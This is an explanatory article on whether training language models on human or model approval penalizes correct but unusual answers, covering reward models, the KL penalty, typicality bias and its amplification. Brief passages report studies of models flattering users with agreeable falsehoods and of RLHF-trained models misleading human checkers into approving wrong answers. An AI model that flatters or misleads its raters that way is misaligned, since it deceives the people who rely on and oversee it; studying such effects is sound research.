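# Does training on human approval penalize correct but unconventional answers?

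## What is approval-based training, and how could it penalize a correct answer?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a vast body of existing writing, after which it can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to answer questions well. They then train it further to develop that tendency. In one widely used method, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind they preferred.

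In approval-based training, a rater judges the output without waiting to see how it turns out, and that judgement is the reward. RLHF is the main example. The rater may be a lay person, an expert or a model standing in for a human. Outcome-rewarded training instead rewards a checked result, such as a won game, a passed test or a verified proof. The difference matters most for answers that are correct but unconventional, because a rater can dislike such an answer, while a test program only records that it passed.

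### From ratings to a reward

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples. This model then produced between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them, which gave up to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this sequence of stages as the standard one.

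*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons rather than correct answers: people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert also points out that the winning answer is only better than the others shown, so all of the answers may be wrong, or all may be right.

Contractors are too slow to rate every answer that a model produces during training. So the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters will prefer. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects these numbers to the raters' choices:

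$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to the same prompt, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their scores. In full, the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is $r(x,y)$. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. As Lambert notes in *Reward Modeling*, only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score does not change this probability. An answer wins half the time against one with an equal score, about 73% of the time with a one-point lead, and about 95% with a three-point lead.

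Training the reward model means running this formula backwards to find the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. If raters pick answer A over answer B in 73 comparisons out of 100, the fit puts A about one point ahead. The fit doesn't depend on why they picked A, so the lead is the same whether B lost because it was wrong or because it was ugly. Lambert makes much the same objection to RLHF in *Lecture 8*, arguing that a single number has to account for helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's psychology and the layout of the rating page.

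The scores are also noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models do about as well. Lambert and Calandra's *The Alignment Ceiling* reports a top accuracy of 60 to 75% on comparisons held back from their training. Both figures measure agreement between judges, not how often a judge preferred an incorrect answer to a correct one.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A penalty restrains the process by charging the model for drifting away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as

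$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

In this expression, $D$ is the collection of prompts, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the model's answers to them. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is the average of $\log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ over answers drawn from $\pi$, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly differences from the reference model are penalized, so a large $\beta$ keeps the trained model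 close to where it started.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, because the reward model's scores are unreliable for answers that are very different.

The penalty itself can discourage unusual answers. If the reference model produces a solution one time in a thousand, raising that to one time in two adds a penalty of $\beta \log 500$, or about $6.2\beta$, each time the solution comes up. A solution that the reference model already gave half the time incurs no penalty if it stays at that rate. The penalty is the same whether the solution is right or wrong, and the reference model's probabilities still influence the policy that optimally balances reward and penalty.

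Two variations change little about this process. Rafailov and colleagues showed how to drop the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons, but their method optimizes the same objective and learns from the same preferences. Many developers also replace human raters with a language model that has instructions on how to judge, so the reward is still based on approval, but the approval comes from a model instead of a person.

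### Checking the result instead

Outcome-rewarded training can use almost the same objective as approval-based training. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models, replaces the reward model with a verification function that returns 10 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. It keeps the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The recipe used roughly 30,000 prompts: school mathematics, competition mathematics, and instructions that a program can check, such as to use a certain format. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds formal proofs, games, and computer code, which a developer can run against tests.

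Developers use preference training largely for tasks where answers can't be checked automatically, such as writing poems or giving career advice. Preference training and training on checked answers are therefore mostly used on different tasks, and they can be compared fairly only on tasks that allow both. *Tulu 3* reports one small comparison on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model did better when trained on the result of the check alone than when the reward model's score was added to it. This is evidence about correct answers, but it comes from one narrow task. The reward model's score seemed to add noise, but the experiment does not show that unusual solutions in particular were penalized.

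Checks make mistakes too. An incorrect program can pass a weak set of tests. Checks can also mark correct answers wrong because of their format. *Tulu 3* reports that on competition mathematics, looking for the final answer in three different ways instead of one fixed format sometimes raised models' scores by up to 10 points, because the models had often ignored the prescribed format.

Both kinds of reward can depend on the final answer or on the steps that lead to it. Raters can rank whole answers or mark them line by line. A program can compare the last number with an answer key or verify each line of a formal proof. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared these approaches on GSM8K in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Models that learned only from final answers got 23.5% of problems wrong, close to the 22.3% for models that imitated solutions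 written by people. But among solutions with the right final answer, one model that learned only from final answers made a mistake in the steps in 12.4% of cases, compared with 3.8% for the best model trained on step-by-step marks.

The raters who supplied those marks could see a reference solution. They were told to flag the first step that stated something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. These instructions allowed for an unusual method, but raters had to judge it with the usual one on the screen.

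### Three ants on a stick

A puzzle illustrates the possible errors. Three ants stand on a stick 100 centimetres long. One is at the 20 cm mark, facing right, and the others are at 50 cm and 90 cm, facing left. Each walks one centimetre per second, and when two ants meet, both turn round at once. When does the last ant fall off?

The textbook solution follows the ants. The first two meet at 15 seconds, at the 35 cm mark, and turn round. The middle ant, now heading right, meets the third at 35 seconds, at the 55 cm mark. It turns again, walks the 55 cm to the left end, and drops off at 90 seconds, later than the other two.

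The unconventional solution is shorter. It ignores the collisions, so the ant at 90 cm has 90 cm to walk and the answer is 90 seconds. This is also correct, because when two identical ants meet and turn round, the scene afterwards is exactly what it would have been if they had walked straight through each other. But a rater in a hurry sees a solution that disregards a condition of the problem.

| | The rater approves | The rater rejects |
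|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | The textbook solution: 90 seconds | "Ignore the collisions": 90 seconds. *False rejection* |
| **Incorrect** | A tidy version of the textbook solution that puts the second meeting at 45 cm: 80 seconds. *False acceptance* | "Ignore the collisions; the stick is 100 cm long": 100 seconds |

A rater makes a false rejection by marking down a correct output, and a false acceptance by marking up an incorrect one. An outcome check on the final number makes neither error here, because it gives a reward of 10 to each correct solution and 0 to the other two.

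The rater's decision is understandable, because the short solution doesn't explain why the collisions do not matter and so looks much like a lucky guess. A model that had merely copied a number from the question might also have written 90, and the check would have given it full credit. A rater who rejects every answer of this kind will reject a lot of bluffing, but also some good mathematics.

Raters usually compare answers, so the harm from rejecting a correct one also depends on which answer they prefer to it. If they prefer the textbook solution to "ignore the collisions", the model still learns to answer 90, and there is no harm on this problem. The harm comes later, with forty ants, when following every collision is hopeless and training has made the shortcut less likely. If raters instead prefer the tidy solution that gives 80 seconds to the shortcut, the model learns a wrong answer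 immediately.

### Unusual in what way?

An answer can be unusual in style, use an unusual method, or be hard to check. People who worry that ratings punish originality often confuse these three properties. The textbook solution written in verse, or as one unbroken line of arithmetic, is unusual in style but has the same steps. The shortcut uses an unusual method. An answer that is hard to check has low legibility, meaning that a rater can't easily and reliably tell whether it is correct.

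A familiar method is not always easier to check than an unusual one. With twenty ants walking each way, there can be 400 collisions, and few raters would finish reading a solution that follows them all, even though the method is familiar. The shortcut of treating the ants as if they pass through each other is unusual, but it takes seconds to check if the answer includes a sentence explaining why it works. Raters are also known to prefer longer answers and certain kinds of formatting, but these preferences concern style and do not show that raters reject correct methods. A model can lose variety of style without becoming less accurate.

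"Unconventional" also needs defining, since an answer may be improbable under the model before rating-based training or unfamiliar to the rater. The shortcut could easily be rare in a model's answers but familiar to a rater who collects puzzles, in which case training on approval would make the model more likely to give it. Rafailov and colleagues hope for a similar effect in code. Programmers' common mistakes fill the training data and excellent code is rarer, so they want preferences to steer a model toward the excellent code. Ratings can do that wherever raters recognize quality.

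Nor is it enough to show that raters make mistakes. If they rejected all correct answers at the same modest rate, the reward model's scores would put right and wrong answers closer together but would still put them in the right order. The worry needs something more specific:

$$P(\text{rejected} \mid \text{correct, unusual}) \;>\; P(\text{rejected} \mid \text{correct, ordinary})$$

Experiments need to measure whether correct answers are rejected more often when they are unusual, and by how much. They also need to test whether training enlarges any difference. Even a small one might grow, because reinforcement learning repeatedly optimizes against the reward model's scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that a small gap between two answers' scores can shift a lot of probability from one to the other when the penalty for departing from the reference model is weak.

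## Do raters mark down correct answers because they are unfamiliar?

There appears to be no published study of whether raters, be they lay people, experts or models, reject correct answers more often when the methods are unusual. Two kinds of study partly answer the question. Some measure how often raters reject correct answers, without sorting the answers by method. Others measure raters' preference for familiar text, without verifying that the answers are correct.

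### Correct answers that graders reject

The closest thing to a test that separates unfamiliar answers from incorrect ones comes from research mathematics. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 70 problems from mathematics faculty, each with a solution by the person who set it. They added nine solutions per problem by language models, four correct and five incorrect, after reading each derivation to confirm whether it was correct. Then they had other models score all the solutions without seeing the right answer. Some raters were general models instructed to judge, and others were reward models that write a short critique before giving a score.

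| Model rater | How often the expert's solution outscored the average incorrect one | How often the average correct solution did |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, judge | 67% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, judge | 53% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, judge | 49% | 81% |
| Qwen3-30B, judge | 47% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B, reward model | 27% | 77% |
| Llama3.3-Nemotron-49B, reward model | 26% | 31% |

GPT-OSS-120B might as well have tossed a coin between the expert's correct solution and the average wrong one. Qwen3-30B did slightly worse than that. It gave above-average scores to 53% of the incorrect solutions and to 46% of the correct ones that experts had written. (Two reward models specialized for mathematics almost never put the expert ahead, but they ranked solutions worse than chance in general, so their failure tells us little about experts' solutions in particular.)

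This is false rejection of correct answers, and it affects one group more than another. But the groups are defined by who wrote the solutions, and an expert's solution needn't use an unusual method. Son and colleagues attribute the gap to style, since the experts wrote tersely and relied on intuition, while model judges can give too much weight to length and standard formatting. One of their examples fits this explanation well. The expert uses fewer words than a language model to solve an algebra problem, but both notice that a certain sum is the identity element and then count the same 11,504 cells.

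The expert solutions did contain the necessary content. When GPT-OSS-120B used each solution as a worked example for closely related problems, the expert's solution helped more than the average wrong one on 83% of problems. Yet the same model had failed to credit these solutions as a judge. It also didn't consistently penalize missing steps. Son and colleagues inspected 112 incorrect solutions that it had scored above average although they were little use as worked examples, and 80 of them skipped steps that a reader would need. The model seems to have overlooked the missing steps because the solutions were polished.

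Model raters also reject ordinary answers. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models the reference solutions to more than 700 standard programming tasks, along with a faulty version of each, and asked whether the code met the requirement. The models frequently rejected the reference solutions, and did so more often when the prompt also asked them to explain their verdict and propose a fix. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that every judge model it tested underestimated the correctness of human-written code by a large margin. Some judges' objections were about matters other than correctness, or about parts of the standard Java library that weren't shown in the code.

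Reference solutions are highly conventional, so these results give only a baseline. A model that faults conventional code will presumably fault unconventional code too, but it may do so at the same rate. Jin and Chen mention that a model reviewer may insist on stylistic "best practices" that the task doesn't require. This would penalize unconventional code more, but they don't measure it.

For proofs, the method itself could plausibly affect the grade. *RefGrader* (2025) reports that a model grader struggles to give fair partial credit when it can't solve the problem by the solution's approach, even if it can solve it another way. Supplying several reference solutions helped. However, this difficulty concerns unfinished solutions. According to the same paper, model graders should do well when they only have to tell a complete, correct proof from the rest, and when they misgraded weak proofs,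 they were mostly too generous.

Other proofs seem to have been marked down for their presentation. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes correct proofs that got almost no marks from a model grader because the solver had first tried another approach that failed. Human graders ignored the failed attempt and marked the final argument. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), a study of solutions to the 2025 USA Math Olympiad, the model o3-mini gave especially low marks to two models that tended to offer several solutions at once or set them out chaotically. It gave its highest marks to a model whose attempts were simpler. The researchers hypothesized that the layout had confused the grader.

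Human experts sometimes reject unfamiliar proofs because their instructions require it. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), judges had to fail any proof that cited a theorem that didn't exist or was too obscure to find immediately online. Any theorem with a Wikipedia article was acceptable. This rule sensibly guards against invented theorems, but it also rejects correct proofs that rely on obscure real ones. The rule alone doesn't show how often this happens. For lay raters, the nearest evidence is that contractors made more mistakes when checking strange mathematics solutions, but that evidence is about how easy the solutions were to follow.

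A step in a solution may deserve a low mark even when the final answer is correct. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) found that models which evaluate step by step give low scores to correct answers more often than models which evaluate the whole solution. It then examined 90 of these apparent false rejections and found a real error in 44.4% of the flagged steps, although the solutions had reached the right answer. Any study that uses the final answer as its standard will therefore overcount false rejections, perhaps by a lot.

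Some step-scoring models learn from labels that no rater supplies. To label a step, developers have a language model continue from it many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a solution correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23, but the step gets a low score because of weaknesses in the model that continues from it. This could systematically penalize unusual methods, since a model is likely to be worst at finishing kinds of arguments it rarely produces. But this is a single example, and it involves routine arithmetic rather than an unusual method.

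### A taste for the typical

There is better evidence that raters like familiar text. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference typicality bias, and they motivate it with older findings from psychology. People tend to like what they have met before, and they tend to find text more truthful when it is easy to process. To look for the same tendency in preference data, Zhang and colleagues split the reward into parts:

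$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good answer $y$ really is, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The middle term is the logarithm of the answer's probability under a base model, which has not been trained on instructions or ratings. The weight that raters give to typicality is $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is positive, they favour the more typical of two equally good answers.

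They estimated $\alpha$ on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to see whether the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They averaged the log-probability over each answer's tokens (words or pieces of words) so that long answers wouldn't look improbable merely because of their length.

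The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. This means that an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival won about 59% of the time instead of 50%. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in the correctness rating, the estimates fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

The effect is moderate and very unlikely to be chance, but its cause is less clear. The correctness ratings are raters' opinions, and nobody verified the answers. A pair with equal ratings may contain two wrong answers, or a right one and a wrong one that the raters couldn't tell apart. If raters also rate typical answers as more correct, then matching on those ratings hides some of the bias. On the other hand, helpfulness depends on more than correctness. A garbled or unfinished answer is improbable under a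 base model, and raters are right to find it less helpful.

A second test covered four more preference datasets and five smaller base models. For each combination, Zhang and colleagues took 2,500 pairs and counted how often the preferred answer was also the more probable one under the model. The paper's text reports 4 to 12 percentage points above chance, but its plot shows 51.6% to 61.7%, so the weakest results are close to chance. The pairs weren't matched for correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the datasets, so not all of them are human.

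Raters who cared only about quality would also produce figures like these if good answers were somewhat more common than bad ones in the text that a base model learns from. In the appendix to a version of the paper submitted to a conference, the figures are described as the rate at which base models agree with human preferences, and are interpreted as a sign that base models already lean toward what people like. The matched pairs from HelpSteer are therefore better evidence of a preference for familiar answers, but they cover only preferences between answers that raters had marked as equally correct.

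### Correct answers that contradict a belief

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) compared well-written answers that agreed with a user's mistake, drawn from common misconceptions, with truthful answers that corrected it. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the agreeable falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the correction higher when the correction also explained why the user was wrong, but for the hardest misconceptions it still favored the falsehood about 45% of the time. People mostly preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

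These raters did reject correct answers that were unfamiliar, in the sense that they contradicted what many people believe. But the false answers both repeated a familiar belief and flattered a user who had just expressed it, so unfamiliarity alone may not explain the rejections. Explanation also seems to matter, since adding one to a bare correction made a large difference to how raters judged the same true claim.

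Something similar happens in mathematics, where there is less room for flattery. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how models grade university-level proofs, includes questions where the statement to be proved is false. A good answer to these gives a counterexample. One such question concerned two conditions for a graph to have a unique minimum spanning tree (the cheapest set of links connecting all its points), and strong models correctly showed that one of the conditions wasn't necessary. Model graders took marks off for this, in one case while describing the answer as "mathematically accurate". The penalty could be small. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview gave 0.9 out of 1, on the grounds that the solver had dismissed the premise. The same graders also gave credit for proofs of false statements. On one algebra problem, human graders gave zero because the claim to be proved was wrong, but the model graders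 missed the error.

Refuting a statement is an unconventional response to a request to prove it, so this evidence bears more directly on the question than most. But a grader that marks down a refutation is mainly penalizing the failure to follow instructions, and it might still accept an unusual proof of the requested statement.

### Do model raters reward predictable writing?

Models now do much of the rating, so their biases matter as much as people's. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, examined why models favour their own writing. Compared with human raters, models gave higher scores to text that was easy for them to predict, whoever had written it. The paper attributes the bias to this preference, since a model's own writing is the easiest for it to predict.

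Training could make this worse. If it teaches a model to write more predictably, it might also teach it to reward predictable writing in others. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (September 2026). They followed two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through training to imitate example answers and then training on preferences. At each stage, the model wrote very short stories for ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. They measured a story's predictability by its average surprisal per token, which is lower when a language model assigns the tokens higher probability. They then estimated how far a judge's choices leaned toward the more predictable story, with length held fixed.

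As expected, the writing became more predictable after training. Measured with an outside model, surprise per token was 24 to 25% lower in the trained Zephyr models' stories than in the base model's, and 7 to 9% lower for OLMo-2. Judgments of which story was better hardly changed. In the central estimates, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point. These estimates are rough because there were only ten prompts, so Nik Khah and Bahreini also calculated how much growth they could have missed. At 95% confidence, the upper bound was 2.7 points for an average pair of stories and about 5 points for the pairs with the largest gaps in predictability.

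This result is reassuring, but it covers a narrow case. The models in both families are small, at 7 billion parameters, and short fiction has no correct answer for a judge to reject. Each pair also compared stories from two different stages of training, so a preference for predictable stories is hard to separate from a preference for stories by better-trained models. The study also measures how training changes the preference, and the OLMo-2 base model already slightly preferred predictable stories before this training. A general preference for predictable text, like the one Wataoka and colleagues found, may well be there from the start.

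One side result shows the opposite preference. Asked which story was more *creative*, an early Zephyr judge chose a scrambled version over the intact one 87% of the time, but when asked which was better, it chose the intact one 88% of the time. A small change in the criterion developers give a model rater can apparently turn a mild preference for ordinary text into a strong preference for nonsense.

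### From liking the familiar to rejecting the correct

If the typicality estimates are right, and raters do favour typical text among equally good answers, we can use the formula to guess how often they would choose an unusual correct answer over a typical wrong one. Suppose they would choose the correct answer 75% of the time if both answers were equally typical. If the correct answer's average log-probability per token were instead lower by one, they would still choose it 63% of the time, with $\alpha$ at 0.57. A gap of one is big, since it makes each token nearly three times less likely on average.

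The gap would have to be about 1.9 to bring them down to 50–50, which is roughly three standard deviations among the matched HelpSteer pairs, or about two using the fit to all the pairs, where answers differ more. For comparison, the gap between the base Zephyr model's stories and those it wrote after its first stage of training was about 0.5. So a bias of this size would make correct but unusual answers lose some comparisons, and they could lose many where raters are already unsure which answer is correct. It wouldn't often outweigh a clear difference in correctness. All this assumes that the bias adds to the effect of correctness, as in the formula.

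A more basic problem with the inference is that the estimates measure how typical the *wording* is, and an unusual method can be described in very typical wording. In the solution to the ants on the stick, "When two ants meet, we can treat them as passing through each other" is ordinary English, and most of what follows is ordinary arithmetic. The one surprising idea might barely affect the average for the whole answer. The textbook solution written in verse, however, would look extremely unusual, so a rater who disliked improbable text would object much more to the poem than to the shortcut.

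It also matters how easily the rater can check the answer, and the best-designed evidence on this comes from images. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) built 45,400 pairs of images in which the correct image is less typical and the typical one is wrong. In one pair, the prompt describes an animal beside a pond with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch, while the other shows a cat but gets the branch wrong. Widely used automatic scoring methods, including some that use a language model as the judge, often scored the typical but wrong image at least as high as the correct one. Six human annotators, who judged a sample of 900 pairs, followed the prompt more closely.

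This is the pattern one would worry about, in which raters prefer familiar answers to correct ones, though people did this less than the automated raters that stand in for them. But these answers were easy to check, since anyone can count branches, and a picture with a cockroach is no harder to check than a picture with a cat. An unusual proof may well be harder to check than a standard one, and the rater may not be able to check it at all.

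A rater who can't check answers has reason to go by familiarity. Suppose 80 out of 100 ordinary-looking answers are correct, but only 30 out of 100 strange-looking ones are. Approving every ordinary answer and rejecting every strange one gets 150 out of 200 right, while approving everything gets 110 right. The first policy rejects all 30 correct strange answers and none of the 80 correct ordinary ones, which is the largest possible gap in false rejection rates. Yet a rater who sees only whether an answer looks strange can't do better.

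Whether strange answers really are worse will vary from task to task, but there is some evidence that they can be. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried and failed to produce pairs of stories that were equally good but differed in predictability. In the eight pairs they read without knowing which story was more predictable, three of the less predictable stories scored 2 or below out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable ones. They judged the more predictable story to be better in six of the eight pairs. The sample is tiny, the two researchers were the raters, and some pairs were chosen for being extreme, but the result shows how researchers could mistake a dislike of incoherence for a dislike of originality.

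Approval-based training treats the 30 correct answers the same way whatever the raters' reasons for rejecting them, because the reward model is trained on the rejections and not the reasons. But the right remedy depends heavily on those reasons. Telling raters to be more open to strange answers would help when they could have checked an answer and didn't, but it would mostly lead them to approve more wrong answers when they can't check.

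### Wrong answers that raters accept

Far more research concerns the opposite error, giving high scores to incorrect work. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that models which score reasoning steps often give high scores to steps that are plausible but wrong. This is partly due to their training data. Even a failed solution usually begins with many correct steps, so most steps are labeled correct and the models learn to favor that label. Proof graders are also too lenient when they lack a reference solution or marking scheme. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, a grader without these materials gave 7 points to a proof for a Putnam competition problem and called it "essentially correct". With them, it found a fatal flaw and gave the proof 1 point.

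Raters usually compare answers, so accepting a wrong answer can also hurt a correct but unusual one. In Son and colleagues' study, judges hurt the experts' solutions both by giving them too little credit and by giving the incorrect solutions too much.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of false acceptance, claims that approval-based training increases it. People checked a model's answers under time limits, before and after RLHF. They were more likely to approve incorrect answers from the trained model, by 24.1 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18.3 points on programming tasks. A later re-examination of the experiments' code has challenged the result. Until that dispute is resolved, neither figure is strong evidence of what training on ratings does to a model.

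## How does a mild preference for the familiar become a strong one in the trained model?

Zhang and colleagues measured a mild preference for typical text. When two answers differ in typicality by one standard deviation, a model that matched this preference would still give the less typical one about four times in ten. But reinforcement learning pushes the model toward whatever scores highest instead of matching raters' choices, so a small, consistent difference in score can become a huge difference in how often the model gives each answer.

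### Two equally good answers

The training goal is to maximize the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model. Imagine that the model has reached the best possible balance between the two, and move a sliver of probability from one answer to another. The total can't improve, or the balance wasn't the best one. This requires the following quantity to be the same for every answer $y$ that the model might give:

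$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the model at the optimum. Solving for it gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $\propto$ means "proportional to", since the probabilities must add up to one. Now put in the reward that a biased rater supplies, $q(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where $q$ is the answer's quality and $\alpha$ is the weight on typicality. As *Verbalized Sampling* also derives, the optimum becomes

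$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\big(q(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The trained model favors familiar answers for two reasons. The 1 in the exponent comes from the penalty, which keeps the model close to its earlier behavior, and the $\alpha/\beta$ comes from the raters' preference for the familiar.

Suppose two answers are equally good, and the reference model gives the familiar one 90% of the time and the unusual one 10%. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the familiar answer's reward is higher by $0.5 \ln 9$, or about 1.1, so a rater prefers it 75% of the time. The trained model's odds in favor of the familiar answer are $9^{1+\alpha/\beta}$ to 1. At $\beta = 0.5$ this is 81 to 1, so the model gives the unusual answer 1.2% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds are 531,441 to 1, and the unusual answer's share falls to about 2 in a million. If the raters had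 no bias, that share would stay at 10% in both cases.

The raters in this example choose the unusual answer 25% of the time, which is more often than the reference model gives it. Yet training makes the answer much rarer. If developers then used the trained model as the reference for a second round at $\beta = 0.5$, with the same raters, the answer's share would fall again, to 0.14%.

An unusual answer can overcome this by being better than the familiar one. To become equally likely, it needs a quality advantage of $(\alpha + \beta)\ln 9$, compared with $\beta \ln 9$ if the raters are unbiased.

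| Raters' bias | Penalty strength | Share of the unusual answer if equally good | Quality lead needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | 10% | 1.10 |
| $\alpha = 0$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | 10% | 0.22 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | 1.2% | 2.20 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.0002% | 1.32 |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the unbiased version and check it in a small simulation. One answer had a reward of 1 and another 0.75, but the reference model produced the worse one nearly seven times as often. The formula predicts that the better answer will become the more likely one once $\beta$ drops below about 0.13, and in the simulation this happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

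Weakening the penalty lets even a slightly better answer win if the raters are unbiased, but if they are biased, the required lead can't fall below $\alpha \ln 9$, the lead at which they are evenly split. If a correct unusual answer has a quality lead of 1 over a familiar wrong one, the biased raters choose it 48% of the time, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the trained model gives it only 4% of the time. Training on unbiased raters would have brought that above 99.9%. With a lead of 2, the answer would reach 99.9% despite the bias.

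So the bias does the most damage when correctness makes only a modest difference to the ratings. The reward reflects quality only as far as raters can see it. When they can't tell the correct answer from the wrong one, they favor the more familiar one.

These figures illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts for a real model. The 0.57 that Zhang and colleagues measured on HelpSteer isn't directly comparable to the 0.5 in the example, because they fitted it to the *average* log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If an unusual method makes the wording less typical by 0.3 per token, the raters' bias gives the familiar method a reward advantage of $0.57 \times 0.3$, or 0.17 points. At $\beta = 0.1$, that multiplies the familiar method's odds by about 5.5, and the unusual method's share falls from 10% to 2%. But if the unusual method amounts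 to one surprising sentence in otherwise ordinary prose, the gap might be only 0.02 per token, and its share would fall only to 9%.

The result depends heavily on the strength of the penalty, $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value, and at that setting even the gap of 0.02 would cut the method's share to about one in 800,000. But other equally small differences in score, including those caused by the reward model's mistakes, would matter just as much and could favor either method.

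### Reward models that exaggerate

The calculation assumes that the reward model learns the raters' bias at its true size, but it may learn a larger one. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they used a language model to write two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, as similar as possible except that one had more of the feature. Three people judged each pair, and so did four reward models trained on the same public collection of preferences.

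Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was slightly negative for people (−0.12) and clearly positive for the reward models (+0.36).

The training data may partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. That is a weak signal, but on the rewritten pairs the reward models' choices about jargon differed from the human majority's more than half the time. The models did not exaggerate the preference for lists, which roughly matched people's. In the training comparisons where only one answer used lists, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time.

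If a reward model exaggerated a taste for the familiar in the same way, the later stages of training would magnify the error. With $\alpha = 0.1$, raters prefer the 90% answer to the 10% one only 55% of the time, and at $\beta = 0.1$ training reduces the unusual answer's share to 1.2%. If the reward model learned $\alpha = 0.3$ from the same raters, training would reduce that share to about 0.015%. This is an analogy, because Bharadwaj and colleagues tested neither familiarity nor correctness. Different people supplied the training preferences and judged the rewritten pairs, so part of the gap may be a difference between the two groups.

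### When raters disagree

An unusual answer can disappear because fewer raters prefer it, even if the reward model doesn't exaggerate their preference. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this *preference collapse*. In their simplest example, 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. A reward model that learns this split perfectly gives the first answer a slightly higher score. A language model trained to maximize the score with no penalty will then give the first answer every time.

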